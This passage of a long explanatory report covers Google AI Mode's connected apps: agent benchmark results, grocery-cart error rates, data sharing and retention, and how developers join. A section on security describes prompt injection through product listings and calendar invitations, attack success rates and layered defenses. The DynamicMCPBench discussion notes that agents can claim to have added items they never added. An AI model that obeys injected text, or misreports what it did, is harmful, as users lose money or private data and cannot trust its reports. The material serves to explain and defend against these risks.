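|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Adds products to the cart | Checks the cart, pays and tracks the order | Easy before payment; afterwards it depends on Instacart and the state of the order |
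| Canva | Shows template options or draft designs | Picks a design, edits it and downloads it | Easy until the user prints or shares the design |
| YouTube Music | Creates a playlist | Saves it and plays it | Easy at any time, by not saving the playlist or by deleting it |

Most mistakes are easy to undo before the hand-off is complete, but not all are easy to notice. A listener will hear a bad song when it plays and can skip it. Someone who is mainly looking at a flyer's colors can miss a wrong date, which costs money once 200 copies are printed. In a cart of 20 products, the user has to check sizes and quantities as well as names, and a wrong pack size looks much like the right one.

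AI Mode adds groceries to the shopping cart in the user's own account. If the user had already put items in that cart for the week, the party snacks could end up among them, and emptying the cart would remove the user's own choices too. A cart tool could avoid this by keeping the new items separate or listing what it had just added, but Google hasn't documented how AI Mode handles a cart that already has something in it.

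MCP does not require AI Mode to stop where it does. According to a glossary by the software company Zuplo, tools in the standard are "model-controlled", meaning a model can call them on its own, based on the conversation. Using a button such as "Add to library" is therefore a product decision, and so is where the user pays. In Shopify's system, an agent turns a cart into a checkout by calling one more tool, and the Instacart app that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT included payment inside the chat.

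## How often such tasks come out right

Google has not published a success rate for connected apps in either AI Mode or the Gemini app, and no journalist or researcher appears to have tested them systematically. The closest thing to a test is the Tom's Guide playlist, which the reviewer doesn't seem to have checked in full. For groceries, the only evidence is the companies' own claims. In *Instacart Brings Agentic Grocery Shopping to Gemini*, Instacart describes the carts it builds from Gemini requests as "accurate, local, and built around how you shop" but gives no figures.

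The next best evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models and grade in the same way. Results depend heavily on the model, and AI Mode has changed models since the launch. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in May 2026, according to its post *A new era for AI Search*, so that model probably handled most connected-app requests in July. Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced it on November 12, according to Southern's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026). Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reports that Google credits Hydrogen with better tool calling and with addressing each part of a question. That should help with long shopping lists, but Google gave no measurements, and the most relevant benchmark scores are for earlier Gemini models.

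### Tasks on real MCP servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks that a model can solve only by using real MCP servers. The tasks draw on 36 servers. One task is to find the share prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google went public, and calculate by what percentage the lowest was below the highest. The prompts never name a tool. For each task, the model gets about 15 tools but needs only about four, and the rest are plausible distractors.

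To grade the model, the researchers split each correct answer into separate factual claims, usually four or five. An AI judge gives the model 1 point for each claim it gets right, 0.5 for a partly right one and 0 for a wrong or missing one. The model passes if it averages at least 0.75. This is fairly lenient, since an answer that leaves out one of four claims can still pass, while a shopper would be less likely to accept an order missing one of four items.

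In late October 2026, the top model on the leaderboard kept by Scale AI, the data company behind the benchmark, was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which passed 88.1% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 83.6%, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, failing about one task in six. Google's models have improved quickly on this benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model in the same line, passed 62.0% under the same grading.

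Bandi and colleagues used an automated system to diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 models. It attributed 63.3% of them to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too soon or combining the results wrongly. The other 36.7% involved the tool calls themselves, for example choosing the wrong tool or filling in an input incorrectly.

For groceries, the most worrying of these errors is stopping too soon, because it leaves items out of the cart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger Google model, passed 78.2% of the tasks. Stopping too soon accounted for 42.8% of its failures, or about 9% of all the tasks it attempted. The problem may be fading, because Bandi and colleagues found that it caused less than 4% of failures in two newer models from other companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Those models more often gathered the right information but combined it incorrectly. The analysis of failures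 doesn't cover Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Agents did much worse on a harder benchmark. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) argue that checking a final answer is unreliable when the data behind it keeps changing, so they score the effects of an agent's actions. This is closer to what matters for a cart, since an agent can say it added the hummus when it didn't. The strongest agents solved only about half of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Accuracy fell from 39% on tasks that needed the shortest chains of tool calls to 13% on those that needed the longest.

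The gap between 88% and about half reflects different tasks and grading as well as different models, so neither number is a good estimate for AI Mode. The decline over longer chains of steps is more informative, because filling a cart can take a search and an addition for every product.

The same model can also do well on one attempt at a task and badly on the next. A Princeton leaderboard scores agents on accuracy and on consistency, meaning how similarly they behave when they repeat a task. On simulated airline customer service, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.8% for accuracy and 0.78 out of 1 for consistency. A prompt that produced a good cart last week may not produce another.

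### Building a whole basket

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, is the benchmark whose tasks are most like a grocery request. It gave models 291 requests for sets of products that have to work together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a meal for a group. The models searched a simulated marketplace. Each request came with a budget and five or six coupons, some of which could not be combined.

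Many different baskets can satisfy a request like that, so there is no single correct basket to compare a model's answer with. The researchers first had an agent find one basket that worked, which proved the task was possible, and wrote the request around it. An AI judge then checked the products in each model's basket against a list of requirements, about eleven per task, while a program checked the coupons and the budget. The model also had to explain its choices clearly and report the prices correctly. A basket counted as a success only if it passed every check.

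GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 61.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.2% when it could reason at length before acting and 35.7% when it couldn't. Because the tasks involved coupons, these scores are too low to represent ordinary AI Mode requests. On the product requirements alone, GPT-5.5 got everything right in 83.8% of baskets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 69.8% with extended reasoning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged whether its own answers met those requirements. This probably made little difference. People who graded a sample of 30 answers by hand agreed with Gemini on 98% of the product requirements, although those answers came from another company's model.

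The models were good at finding suitable individual products. They failed most often on requirements that linked several items, such as whether an accessory fits the main product, and next most often on quantities. Requirements about the store were the easiest. Google's sample prompt for eight adults requires skills the models were weaker at, since the snacks and drinks have to add up to enough for the group. But only three of the 291 tasks were for drinks and party food, so the benchmark provides little evidence about parties in particular.

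### Why a long list is harder than a single item

A model can be very good at choosing products and still get most long carts slightly wrong. Suppose it matches each item correctly with probability p, and that a mistake on one item makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. The chance that a cart of n items is entirely right is then pⁿ. For 20 items at 98% each:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of such carts would contain at least one mistake, though usually just one. About 27% would have exactly one wrong item and 6% would have two or more. The 98% is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. The result is very sensitive to it:

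| Items in the cart | Cart entirely right at 95% per item | At 98% per item | At 99.5% per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 90% |
| 40 | 13% | 45% | 82% |

To get 95% of 20-item carts entirely right, a system would have to match about 99.74% of items correctly, which means roughly one mistake in every 390 items.

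Li, Mao and colleagues saw this build-up as requests included more requirements. The share of individual requirements that models missed rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6%, but the share of baskets that met every requirement fell substantially.

But real mistakes are not fully independent. If a model misreads the number of guests, it gets every quantity wrong. The JD.com results suggest that mistakes do cluster. With about eleven requirements per task and a miss rate of 4.8%, independent errors would leave about 59% of baskets faultless, but the average across all the models and settings was 67% (the match with the cart figure above is a coincidence). For a given accuracy per item, clustering means more perfect carts and a few very bad ones. In the extreme case, 98% of 20-item carts would be perfect and the other 2% would be entirely wrong. Shoppers would probably prefer that, because such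 a cart is easy to notice.

### What the user's check catches

Near the top of its launch report, Android Central advised, "Make sure to verify everything the AI has done for you." The hand-off to Instacart is a natural time to do this, because a user who spots a wrong item there can fix it in a few seconds rather than having to ask for a refund, go to a shop or do without after delivery.

Checking the cart before paying also makes it more likely to be entirely right. If each item in the 20-item cart has a 98% chance of being right and the user fixes nine mistakes out of ten, the chance that a given item is still wrong at payment falls from 2% to 0.2%, and about 96% of carts are entirely right. A mediocre system whose user checks carefully can therefore get more carts right than a much better system that nobody checks.

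Nine out of ten is plausible for wrong products but optimistic for missing ones. The screen shows a wrong product's name, picture and price, so the user only has to recognize that they didn't want it. To notice a missing product, the user has to remember what should be there or compare the cart with a list.

If half of the mistakes are omissions, and the user catches 90% of the wrong products but only 50% of the missing ones, about 89% of carts would be entirely right at payment, instead of 96%. Most of the remaining mistakes would be missing items. These catch rates are guesses too, but omissions would be the larger problem with almost any realistic pair of rates.

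How easily a user can spot a missing item depends on the request. If they asked for the ingredients of a mushroom risotto, the recipe is probably still in the conversation, and they can check the cart against it. If they asked for "healthy snacks and drinks", they have no list to check against. Asking AI Mode to write one out before it fills the cart would solve this, and comparing the number of products in the cart with the number on the list is a quick way to see whether any are missing.

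Carefully checking 40 products takes time, so the user loses some of the convenience that led them to ask AI Mode.

### How well the benchmarks fit these apps

Several things should make the connected apps more reliable than the benchmark scores suggest. AI Mode chooses from a handful of apps, whereas MCP-Atlas mixes the right tools with distractors. Instacart can also use live stock data and the household's past orders, which none of the tested models had. And the user can correct the cart in conversation, while MCP-Atlas grades a single reply to a single prompt.

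Software designed for a specific task can improve a model's results more than extra training does. *RealWorldShop* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, which succeeded on 49% of shopping requests that combined several aims. Extra training raised this to 57%, and adding software to guide the model through the steps of shopping raised it to 76%. Google and Instacart have good reason to build similar software, but neither has described any.

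A connected app also avoids some of the trouble that agents have with ordinary websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that an agent may fail on a live online shop through its own error or because the site blocks it or leaves out information. Instacart, by contrast, supplies the connection for AI Mode's requests and wants them to succeed.

But people expect a search engine to answer quickly, and less time to reason would probably mean more mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.6% at its "high" reasoning setting, and extended reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on JD.com's baskets by almost 15 points. In MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Pro took about 50 seconds per task. Google hasn't said how long AI Mode lets its model reason before it fills a cart.

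MCP-Atlas mostly tests whether a model can find and report facts, so it is a better guide to the newer Experian and H&R Block features, which return figures, than to a flyer made in Canva. Canva and YouTube Music requests are largely a matter of taste, so a pass rate means little for them, though some parts have right answers, such as the date on an invitation or the number of songs in a playlist.

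For groceries, a short list of named products should come out right most of the time, while a long, loosely worded party order will probably lead to a mistake or two. These are guesses, but Instacart could replace them with a measurement by counting how often users remove, swap or add products after AI Mode fills the cart and before they pay.

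## What data is shared and what the security risks are

Google and Instacart both keep records of a grocery request made in AI Mode, each under its own privacy policy. Google's terms for Search describe in some detail what Google keeps. Its terms for the Gemini app are a better guide to what Google shares with connected apps, but sharing in Search may not match them exactly.

### What passes between Google and an app

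Google's sample request was for healthy snacks and drinks for eight adults. Google receives the whole conversation, including this request, and has to send Instacart enough information to build the cart. Under MCP, Instacart's server would receive the token from account linking and the inputs for each tool call, such as "hummus" and a quantity, but it wouldn't need the rest of the conversation.

But the model writes those inputs, so the amount of detail in them can vary. Suppose the user mentioned that one guest is pregnant. The model could search only for alcohol-free drinks, or it could include the reason in the search. The cart might be the same either way, but if the model included the reason, Instacart would also receive information about the guest's health.

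Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the data that the Gemini app exchanges with connected apps, including information from the user's chats, device, preferences and location, and content from the apps themselves. When Gemini carries out a task, it shares the data "necessary" to complete it. These terms are for the Gemini app, but AI Mode probably sends Instacart much the same kinds of data, since the two products seem to share a connection.

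Instacart also sends data back to Google. Because Instacart tailors stores and products to the household, its replies can reveal things the user never typed, such as which brand of yogurt the household likes or roughly where it lives.

Canva could reveal much more, because an account may hold years of work. Canva's help page on assistant actions lists tools that search existing designs, read their full text and images, and retrieve presenter notes and comments. The actions vary between assistants, so AI Mode may have only a few of them. Access matters more if the account contains an unreleased product plan than if it contains only party invitations. A team administrator can turn the connector off for everyone on the team, and Canva says existing connections then stop working.

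Canva's *Usage policy* also sets rules for companies that build on its MCP server. They may not search through or index a user's designs unless the user deliberately asks them to, and they may not keep data longer than they need to run the service. They also may not use Canva data, prompts or outputs to train or improve outside AI models.

The last rule seems to conflict with Google's terms for Search, which let Google save data from connected apps and use saved history to train its models. Google may filter out Canva data before training, or the two companies may have a separate agreement that overrides Canva's general policy. A user can't tell from the published terms which rule applies to their flyer.

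Once an app receives data, the app's own policy governs what happens to that data. A service can be linked to Google and still have controversial practices. Google named the AI notetaker Granola as a coming addition to the Gemini app in August, less than two weeks after a proposed class action accused Granola of recording meetings without telling most participants, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Granola isn't among the apps known to work in Search.

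### What Google keeps

Google is changing the setting that controls AI Mode's records. Web & App Activity used to cover Search and many other Google products. A new setting called Search Services History is gradually replacing it for Search, Maps, Shopping and several related services, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Web & App Activity still applies to people who haven't received the change.

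Google carries over each person's earlier choice, so someone who had Web & App Activity on will also have Search Services History on. The new history may also include images, files and audio, depending on a separate "Save media" option.

Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists searches, AI Mode's responses and "Data from apps you connect to Search services" as examples of saved data. Google's record of the grocery request could therefore include the data Instacart returned as well as the prompt.

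Google uses this history to personalize its services and to develop new ones, including by training generative AI models. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read some of the searches and AI responses to judge their quality and suggest better responses. Google disconnects the data from the user's account before using it for training or giving it to contractors to review. It keeps training data for up to four years.

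Disconnecting a conversation from an account doesn't necessarily make it anonymous. If a user typed their name and street address into a prompt, the text would still identify them. Google has filters to remove such details, but says only that they catch "a broad range" of identifying information, so some could remain.

When Search Services History is off, Google still uses a request to produce the response, but it doesn't save new activity in the account's history or use it for training unless the user sends feedback. Feedback on an AI Mode answer includes the most recent query and its results, according to Google's help page on AI Mode, so a user who reports a bad Instacart cart may also send Google the request that produced it.

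A second setting determines whether linked services affect the rest of Search. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists data from third-party services linked to the user's Google Account among the information that can shape results. Linking Instacart to fill one cart could therefore influence later recommendations, such as those for recipes. Turning this setting off stops the personalization but doesn't delete any history.

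The Gemini app has separate settings and different retention periods, so changing one product's settings doesn't change the other's.

| | AI Mode in Search | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Search Services History, or Web & App Activity until the change arrives | Keep activity |
| How long Google keeps history in the account | For the period the user chooses, or indefinitely | 18 months by default |
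| Copies detached from the account | Training data, for up to four years | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to three years |
| When the setting is off | Google doesn't save new activity to the account's history | Google keeps new chats for 72 hours |
| Advertising | History can shape ads, depending on the user's settings | Google doesn't use chats to show ads |

The difference in advertising between AI Mode and the Gemini app matters most for shopping requests. Someone who plans a baby shower in AI Mode may later see related ads if their settings allow it. Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini app chats this way.

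### When Personal Intelligence is also on

When Personal Intelligence is on, AI Mode can add data Google already holds about the user, including their calendar, to a request. Google's *5 ways AI Mode in Search helps you enjoy the real world* gives the example of a user looking for cooking classes who gets suggestions that fit their schedule. AI Mode can also write to the calendar, as Search Engine Journal reported when Google added the connection.

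When Personal Intelligence and the Canva connection are used together, AI Mode can read a user's calendar entry and pass some of its contents to Canva. In Engadget's example of a party flyer, the entry might contain the date, the time, the home address and a code for the front gate. Without Personal Intelligence, the user types in the details they want on the flyer.

The flyer needs the date, the time and perhaps the address, but not the gate code. If the model passed on the whole calendar entry, Canva could receive the code even if it never appeared in the design. Canva would then hold its copy under its own policy, and deleting the calendar entry would not remove that copy.

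Google may also hold more data about the user. Search trains its models on summaries, excerpts and inferences that it produces from relevant items in a person's Gmail inbox, calendar or photo library while answering a request. Google says it doesn't train them directly on the whole inbox, calendar or library. When an email or file is short or especially relevant, however, the "summary" may include all of it. Calendar entries are usually only a few lines long, so the model could easily use an entire entry.

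Human reviewers see a subset of these summaries and excerpts, after Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in them. Google advises people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is hard to follow for an email account or calendar, since few people know everything in theirs.

When a user turns on the connection, their consent covers all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and Translate, not just AI Mode. The connection also affects people who didn't consent, because calendars and emails contain information about friends, relatives and colleagues. For the Gemini app, Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* states that Google uses connected data to produce insights about the user's relationships and the "people in your world".

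### What unlinking and deleting remove

Unlinking Instacart stops future access but doesn't delete data already shared. In August, PPC Land said it was still unclear whether disconnecting an app from Gemini also deleted the related data from the user's Gemini activity. Google's October privacy notice says that, for the Gemini app, it doesn't. The notice also says that deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete data that other apps have already received.

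Google says that disconnecting Gmail or Photos from Search leaves any related data in Search Services History, where Google can still use it for training. Instacart and Canva data probably stay there too, because Google treats data from connected apps as part of that history.

| Action | What it stops or removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the link to Instacart or Canva | Google's access to the account at that service | Google's saved history and the service's own records |
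| Disconnect Gmail, Photos or Calendar | Search's access to that source | Related data already in Search Services History |
| Turn off Search Services History | Saving new activity to the account's history | Past history, until the user or auto-delete removes it |
| Delete Search Services History | Past activity saved in the account | The app's records and probably any detached training data |

A service such as Canva may also have access to some of the user's Google data. Google lists that access separately from the account link and gives it its own "Remove access" control, but the "Delete all" button that PPC Land describes for Search should remove both.

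Deleting an AI Mode conversation can also take more than one step. If the user started from an AI Overview and then moved into AI Mode, Google may save two entries, and deleting the AI Mode entry leaves the original search in place. To remove a grocery request completely, the user would have to delete the link and both entries, then ask Instacart about its copy.

### The privacy objection and Google's reply

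Critics object that these features encourage people to trade more and more personal data to Google, and now to other companies, for convenience. PPC Land describes a tension between richer personalization and the broader data access it requires. The objection predates connected apps. Help Net Security's *Google ties AI Search to Gmail and Photos, raising new privacy questions* covered the earlier arrival of Personal Intelligence in AI Mode.

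In *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, Google says that people choose whether to connect apps such as Gmail and Photos, that they can turn the connections off at any time, and that it doesn't train directly on their whole inbox or photo library. Connected apps are also optional, because the user has to agree to each link.

The reply is convincing about access, since a person who never links Instacart or turns on Personal Intelligence avoids most of the risks described here and can still use AI Mode. It is less convincing about data that has already been shared, because turning off a connection doesn't retrieve it.

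Users opt in to linking an app, but the setting that lets Google save the resulting data and train on it may already have been on for years. Because the controls are separate, users can, for example, keep Instacart linked while turning off history, but they can also easily change one setting and assume that the others have changed too.

### How text from an app can mislead the model

The risks described so far come from companies using data as their terms allow. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model wrongly treats that text as instructions.

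Connected apps create a security risk because their replies go to the model. The model should treat a product listing, the text of a template or the title of a playlist only as information. But a language model receives instructions and information as text in the same conversation, and it can't always distinguish them. Someone who writes a listing could therefore try to influence what the model does next.

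The danger depends on who can write the text AI Mode reads. Instacart's own software produces the stock figures, but brands and retailers may supply product descriptions. Canva designs can contain comments from anyone the owner has shared them with, although AI Mode may not be able to read comments. With Personal Intelligence on, the model may also read emails from strangers and calendar invitations from other people.

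In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that malicious calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini assistant take actions its user hadn't asked for, including controlling smart-home devices. The researchers reported the problem to Google before publishing, and Google added protections. They did not test AI Mode, which had no connected apps at the time.

Measured success rates for attacks rise sharply with the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. Against Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that AI Mode has offered, about one attack in eight succeeded on a single attempt, about 61% within ten attempts and about 92% within a hundred. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were lower, at about 5%, 34% and 63%.

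These figures are a poor estimate of the risk in AI Mode today. They are a year old, and AI Mode now uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen by default, which may be more resistant. The test also measured models without the filters a company can put around a finished product. But the figures do show why a low attack success rate on one attempt isn't enough protection. A single malicious product listing could appear in thousands of people's searches, and an attack that worked on 1% of 10,000 requests would affect 100 of them.

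*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), by Google's security team, describes several defenses for Gemini. Google says it trains the model on examples of attacks and uses separate classifiers to detect malicious instructions. It also adds reminders to keep the model on the user's task, removes suspicious links from responses, asks the user to confirm certain risky actions and notifies the user when it has blocked an attack. AI Mode may well use similar protections, since it runs on Gemini models, but Google was describing the Gemini app and its Workspace products.

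Using several layers of defense makes sense because each one can fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. It is therefore safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do than to rely on the model to recognize every attack.

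### How far the hand-off limits the harm

The hand-off to the app is one such limit. If a misleading listing put an expensive olive oil in the Instacart cart, the user would still have to pay for it in Instacart and could remove it first. An unwanted song or a strange flyer is even less serious. In these cases prompt injection has roughly the same effect as an ordinary mistake by the model, and the user can catch either by checking the result in the app.

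This protection applies only to tasks that end with a hand-off. Google's Search help includes an article titled "Make purchases and manage orders directly from AI Mode," so AI Mode doesn't always leave payment to another app. In the Gemini app, Google warns that the model can make mistakes such as "making purchases or sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". Users can choose how often Gemini must ask permission before acting, from "Don't allow" to "Always allow".

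The hand-off does much less to protect private data. The model sends information to an app as soon as it makes a tool call, before the user sees the cart or flyer. If the model has been misled into including details from the calendar, checking the result afterward can't undo the disclosure. The user may not notice it, because a cart shows the products the model found but not necessarily everything it sent.

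An attacker only benefits, however, if the information reaches them. A call to Instacart sends data to Instacart, not to whoever wrote the product listing, so the attacker would also need a way to see it there or another way to get it out of the conversation. Stealing data through a grocery order is therefore harder than stealing it through an agent that can send emails or open any website. Canva is riskier in this respect because people make designs to share them.

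Conversations are most exposed when they combine private data, text from outsiders and a tool that can send information elsewhere. A Canva flyer based on the user's calendar can involve all three, while a YouTube Music playlist made with Personal Intelligence off involves little private data. The Experian and H&R Block apps increase the potential harm because a conversation may still contain a credit score or an income figure when the user moves on to another task.

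Users can reduce the exposure by starting a new conversation after a financial question and by typing a party's details themselves instead of connecting the calendar. Disconnecting unneeded sources is more reliable than starting a new conversation, because Google may still use recent searches as context even when Search Services History is off.

PPC Land's July and August reports on connected apps don't mention any attack or data leak involving these apps in AI Mode. That is only mildly reassuring, because the second report appeared less than a month after the launch, when the feature had three apps and few people had had time to try it.

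## How a company gets its app into AI Mode

When connected apps arrived in Search in July 2026, Google hadn't published a way for companies to apply. Mistry and Araújo wrote only that Google was "working with a range of partners". Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google hadn't explained how companies could join or whether it planned a broader route. App makers therefore couldn't tell whether to approach Google or wait for it to expand to their category.

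Software companies had the same difficulty with the Gemini app. A vendor in the Google developer forum thread *How can third-party software vendors integrate with Gemini Spark* notes that GitHub, Asana and HubSpot already have connections and asks whether other companies can apply or must wait for an invitation. Amit Kothari, writing for the workflow software company Tallyfy, describes the connections to Canva, OpenTable and Instacart as "negotiated deals" and advises companies that want one to find a contact in Google's partnerships team. Kothari is an outsider, but his account fits Google's own reference to partners.

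Companies had one way to reach Gemini users without a deal. According to Kothari, from mid-2026 anyone with a personal account could paste an MCP server's address into the settings of Gemini Spark, Google's background agent. But each customer had to find and add the address, and adding it didn't make the app available in AI Mode.

### From sign-up to release

The Connected Apps Platform, which Google opened as a preview on October 28, gave companies a public route into Search. The process runs roughly as follows:

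1. The developer joins a waitlist and waits for Google to grant access.
2. The developer builds a connection, using either a cloud-hosted MCP server or an Android app.
3. The developer registers the app in the Google Connected Console, the website for managing connected apps.
4. A group of testers tries the app.
5. The developer sends the app to Google for review.
6. Once Google approves the app, the developer decides when to release it.

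The developer also chooses whether the app appears in Search, the Gemini app or both. A company could start with the Gemini app and add Search later, as Google has done with several partners.

Rao reports that only US-based developers can join the preview for now. Google plans to add "more developers, markets, and Google products" over the coming months. Rijo takes the mention of Google products to mean the platform will eventually extend beyond Search and the Gemini app, although Google named no other product.

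The US restriction doesn't seem to apply to companies that work with Google directly. Localiza, a Brazilian car rental company, was already in the Gemini app when the preview opened. The grocery chains that Google added to Search on November 20 may also have had direct deals, since three weeks would have been a short time to get through the waitlist, build a connection, test it and pass review.

### Cloud server or Android app

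One route is a cloud-hosted MCP server, a program the company runs on the internet to receive requests from Google's systems. The other is AppFunctions, a set of Android programming interfaces that let an app offer some of its functions to an assistant on the same phone. For example, a notes app might offer a "create note" function, which the assistant could use without the user opening the app.

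| | Cloud-hosted MCP server | Android app with AppFunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Where the action runs | On the company's server | In the app on the user's phone |
| What the user needs | Usually an account with the service | The installed app, and often an account |
| How changes reach users | The company updates its server | Users install a new version of the app |
| Requests from a desktop computer | Should work | Google's announcement doesn't explain |

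The Android route could suit an app that keeps its data on the phone, such as a voice recorder. The company wouldn't have to build a public server, and the user may already be signed in to the app. But the company would have less control over updates, because a fix to a function would reach users only when they updated the app, whereas a fix on a server reaches everyone at once.

The Android route seems unlikely to work well for searches on a desktop computer. Suppose a ticket seller supports only AppFunctions, and someone on a laptop asks AI Mode to find concert seats. Google could leave the ticket app out of the available choices or pass the request to the person's Android phone. The second option would work only if the phone was switched on and online, with the app installed, and it wouldn't help iPhone owners.

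Rijo notes that it is also unclear whether some features are available through only one of the two routes. Until Google clarifies these points, a cloud server is the safer choice for a company that wants to reach all AI Mode users.

### Testing and review

Google illustrated the console with a ticketing app called Tixframe, which had 12 testers and hadn't yet gone to the public. A group that small should find obvious problems, such as a tool that never works, but it could easily miss occasional ones. If each tester made ten requests, a fault that affected 1% of requests at random would go unseen about 30% of the time:

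0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

Developers need to keep monitoring an app after release. The console shows traffic, latency (how long a request takes) and errors. A jump in errors could mean a tool is broken, and high latency could mean users are waiting too long for a cart.

A developer can't tell from these figures whether users got what they wanted, because a server can carry out a mistaken order quickly and without returning an error.

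According to the console, developers submit an app once they are happy with it and, after approval, choose when to release it to users. A ticket company, for example, could get approval in the spring and hold the release until its summer concerts go on sale. The company would not control how often AI Mode picked its app.

A single review also can't catch changes a company later makes to its MCP server, such as adding a tool, rewriting a description or making an existing tool collect more data. Google seems to keep a copy of each app's tool list, and it could compare that copy with later versions to find new tools or rewritten descriptions, but not changes in what the server does with a request. Google didn't explain in its announcement whether updates need another review.

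### What Google requires of an app

An app has to work with one of the two technical routes and pass Google's review. Under the policy Southern reported, Google could reject an app for a misleading description.

The existing apps give some idea of which categories Google will accept. Rao lists health, productivity, commerce and event ticketing among the categories covered by the 50 or so connected apps, and Google has since brought credit checks and tax estimates to Search. But the fact that Google works with Experian doesn't mean it would approve a little-known lender. The categories are also split between the Gemini app and Search, so one that Google accepts in the Gemini app may not be available in Search yet.

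Google's announcement left several questions that a company would want answered before it spent money on a connection:

- **Fees.** Google didn't announce a charge for joining or a commission on orders, but it didn't promise that the platform would be free either.
- **Access.** Google didn't give the number of developers in the first phase or an end date for the preview.
- **Countries and languages.** The preview is for US developers, but that doesn't settle where their apps will be available.
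- **Data.** Google didn't set out what user data it would exchange with developers.
- **Competition between apps.** Google didn't explain how it chooses between two apps that can do the same task.

The question about data affects how a company builds its tools. A restaurant booking service needs a date, a time and the number of guests. It might also ask about the occasion so that it can suggest a suitable table, but that would collect more personal information. Asking only for what the booking requires would be prudent under almost any data policy and would leave less to change if Google tightened its rules.

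### Using the same server for ChatGPT

OpenAI, which also uses MCP, opened ChatGPT to outside developers' apps about ten months before Google's preview. Adspirer's *How to Submit a ChatGPT App* (2025), a developer's account of the process, covers setting up an MCP server, configuring OAuth for account linking and verifying a domain (proving control of the server's web address).

OpenAI also reviews apps. Every developer is expected to follow the policies in its submission guidelines, which are part of *Apps SDK*, the documentation for building ChatGPT apps. According to the guidelines, users expect apps that are "safe, useful, and respectful of their privacy", and developers expect a fair and transparent process.

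Reviewers need a working account to test an app that acts on a user's behalf, which can be hard to provide. In *Submitting a plugin with only Google OAuth-based login*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer says that the submission form asks for a username and password, but their app accepts only Google sign-in. Someone replying suggests creating a separate Google account for the reviewers and turning off two-factor authentication, the extra check at sign-in. This is reasonable only if the account contains no real customer data. Google's reviewers will probably need test accounts too, since they can't properly check a grocery app without filling a cart.

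Google and OpenAI both accept MCP, so a company can in principle use one server for both, as Rijo points out. A ticket seller with a ChatGPT app wouldn't have to rebuild its event search or seat selection, but it would still have to register with Google, set up account linking there and go through a second review.

The company would also need to test its tools again with Google's models. Experiments on tool selection have found that models respond differently to the same names and input fields, so a description that works well in ChatGPT may work less well in AI Mode. The two products may also support different versions of MCP. The July 2026 revision changed how servers keep track of a task between requests, so a server shared by both products might have to handle both methods.

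Some features may not carry over from ChatGPT to AI Mode, such as the payment inside the chat that OpenAI announced for Instacart's ChatGPT app. A shared server could handle product search and the cart for both services, but it would need to offer the payment tool only to ChatGPT. A company that chose AppFunctions for Google would have less to reuse, because it would still need an MCP server for ChatGPT.

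## What changes for app companies, websites and competitors

### Instacart and Canva

Instacart hopes AI Mode will bring it orders it wouldn't otherwise get. When an analyst on the *Q2 2026 Maplebear Inc Earnings Call* (2026) (Maplebear is Instacart's legal name) asked what the connections to Gemini and AI Mode meant for the business, chief executive Chris Rogers called Gemini "an incremental demand channel" but said the company had nothing material to report yet from any of its AI partnerships.

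"Nothing material" could still mean many orders. Instacart handled 90.3 million orders in the quarter, so 1% would be about 900,000. But the quarter ended in June, before AI Mode had any connected apps.

The main risk for Instacart is losing advertising revenue. Brands pay to show their products to people who are browsing, and people browse less when AI Mode has already filled their cart. Advertising and other revenue made up about 30% of Instacart's total revenue in the third quarter, or $3.62 per order (Rijo, 2026, *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal*). According to Retail TouchPoints' *CEO Chris Rogers Shares AI and Ad Strategy*, 9,000 brands advertise on the platform.

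Whether AI Mode is worth it for Instacart depends on how many of the orders are new. Total revenue comes to about $12 per order. Suppose an order that starts in AI Mode brings in only half the usual advertising revenue. Each order that moves there from Instacart's own app then costs the company about $1.81, while each new order earns it about $10.17. The share of new orders at which Instacart breaks even is:

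share of ad revenue lost × advertising's share of total revenue = 0.5 × 30% = 15%

If AI Mode orders brought in no advertising revenue, 30% of them would have to be new. These figures are for revenue, and the threshold for profit is probably higher because an ad costs less to deliver than a bag of groceries. However, the $331 million may include revenue from advertising technology that Instacart supplies for grocers' own websites, which AI Mode carts wouldn't affect in the same way.

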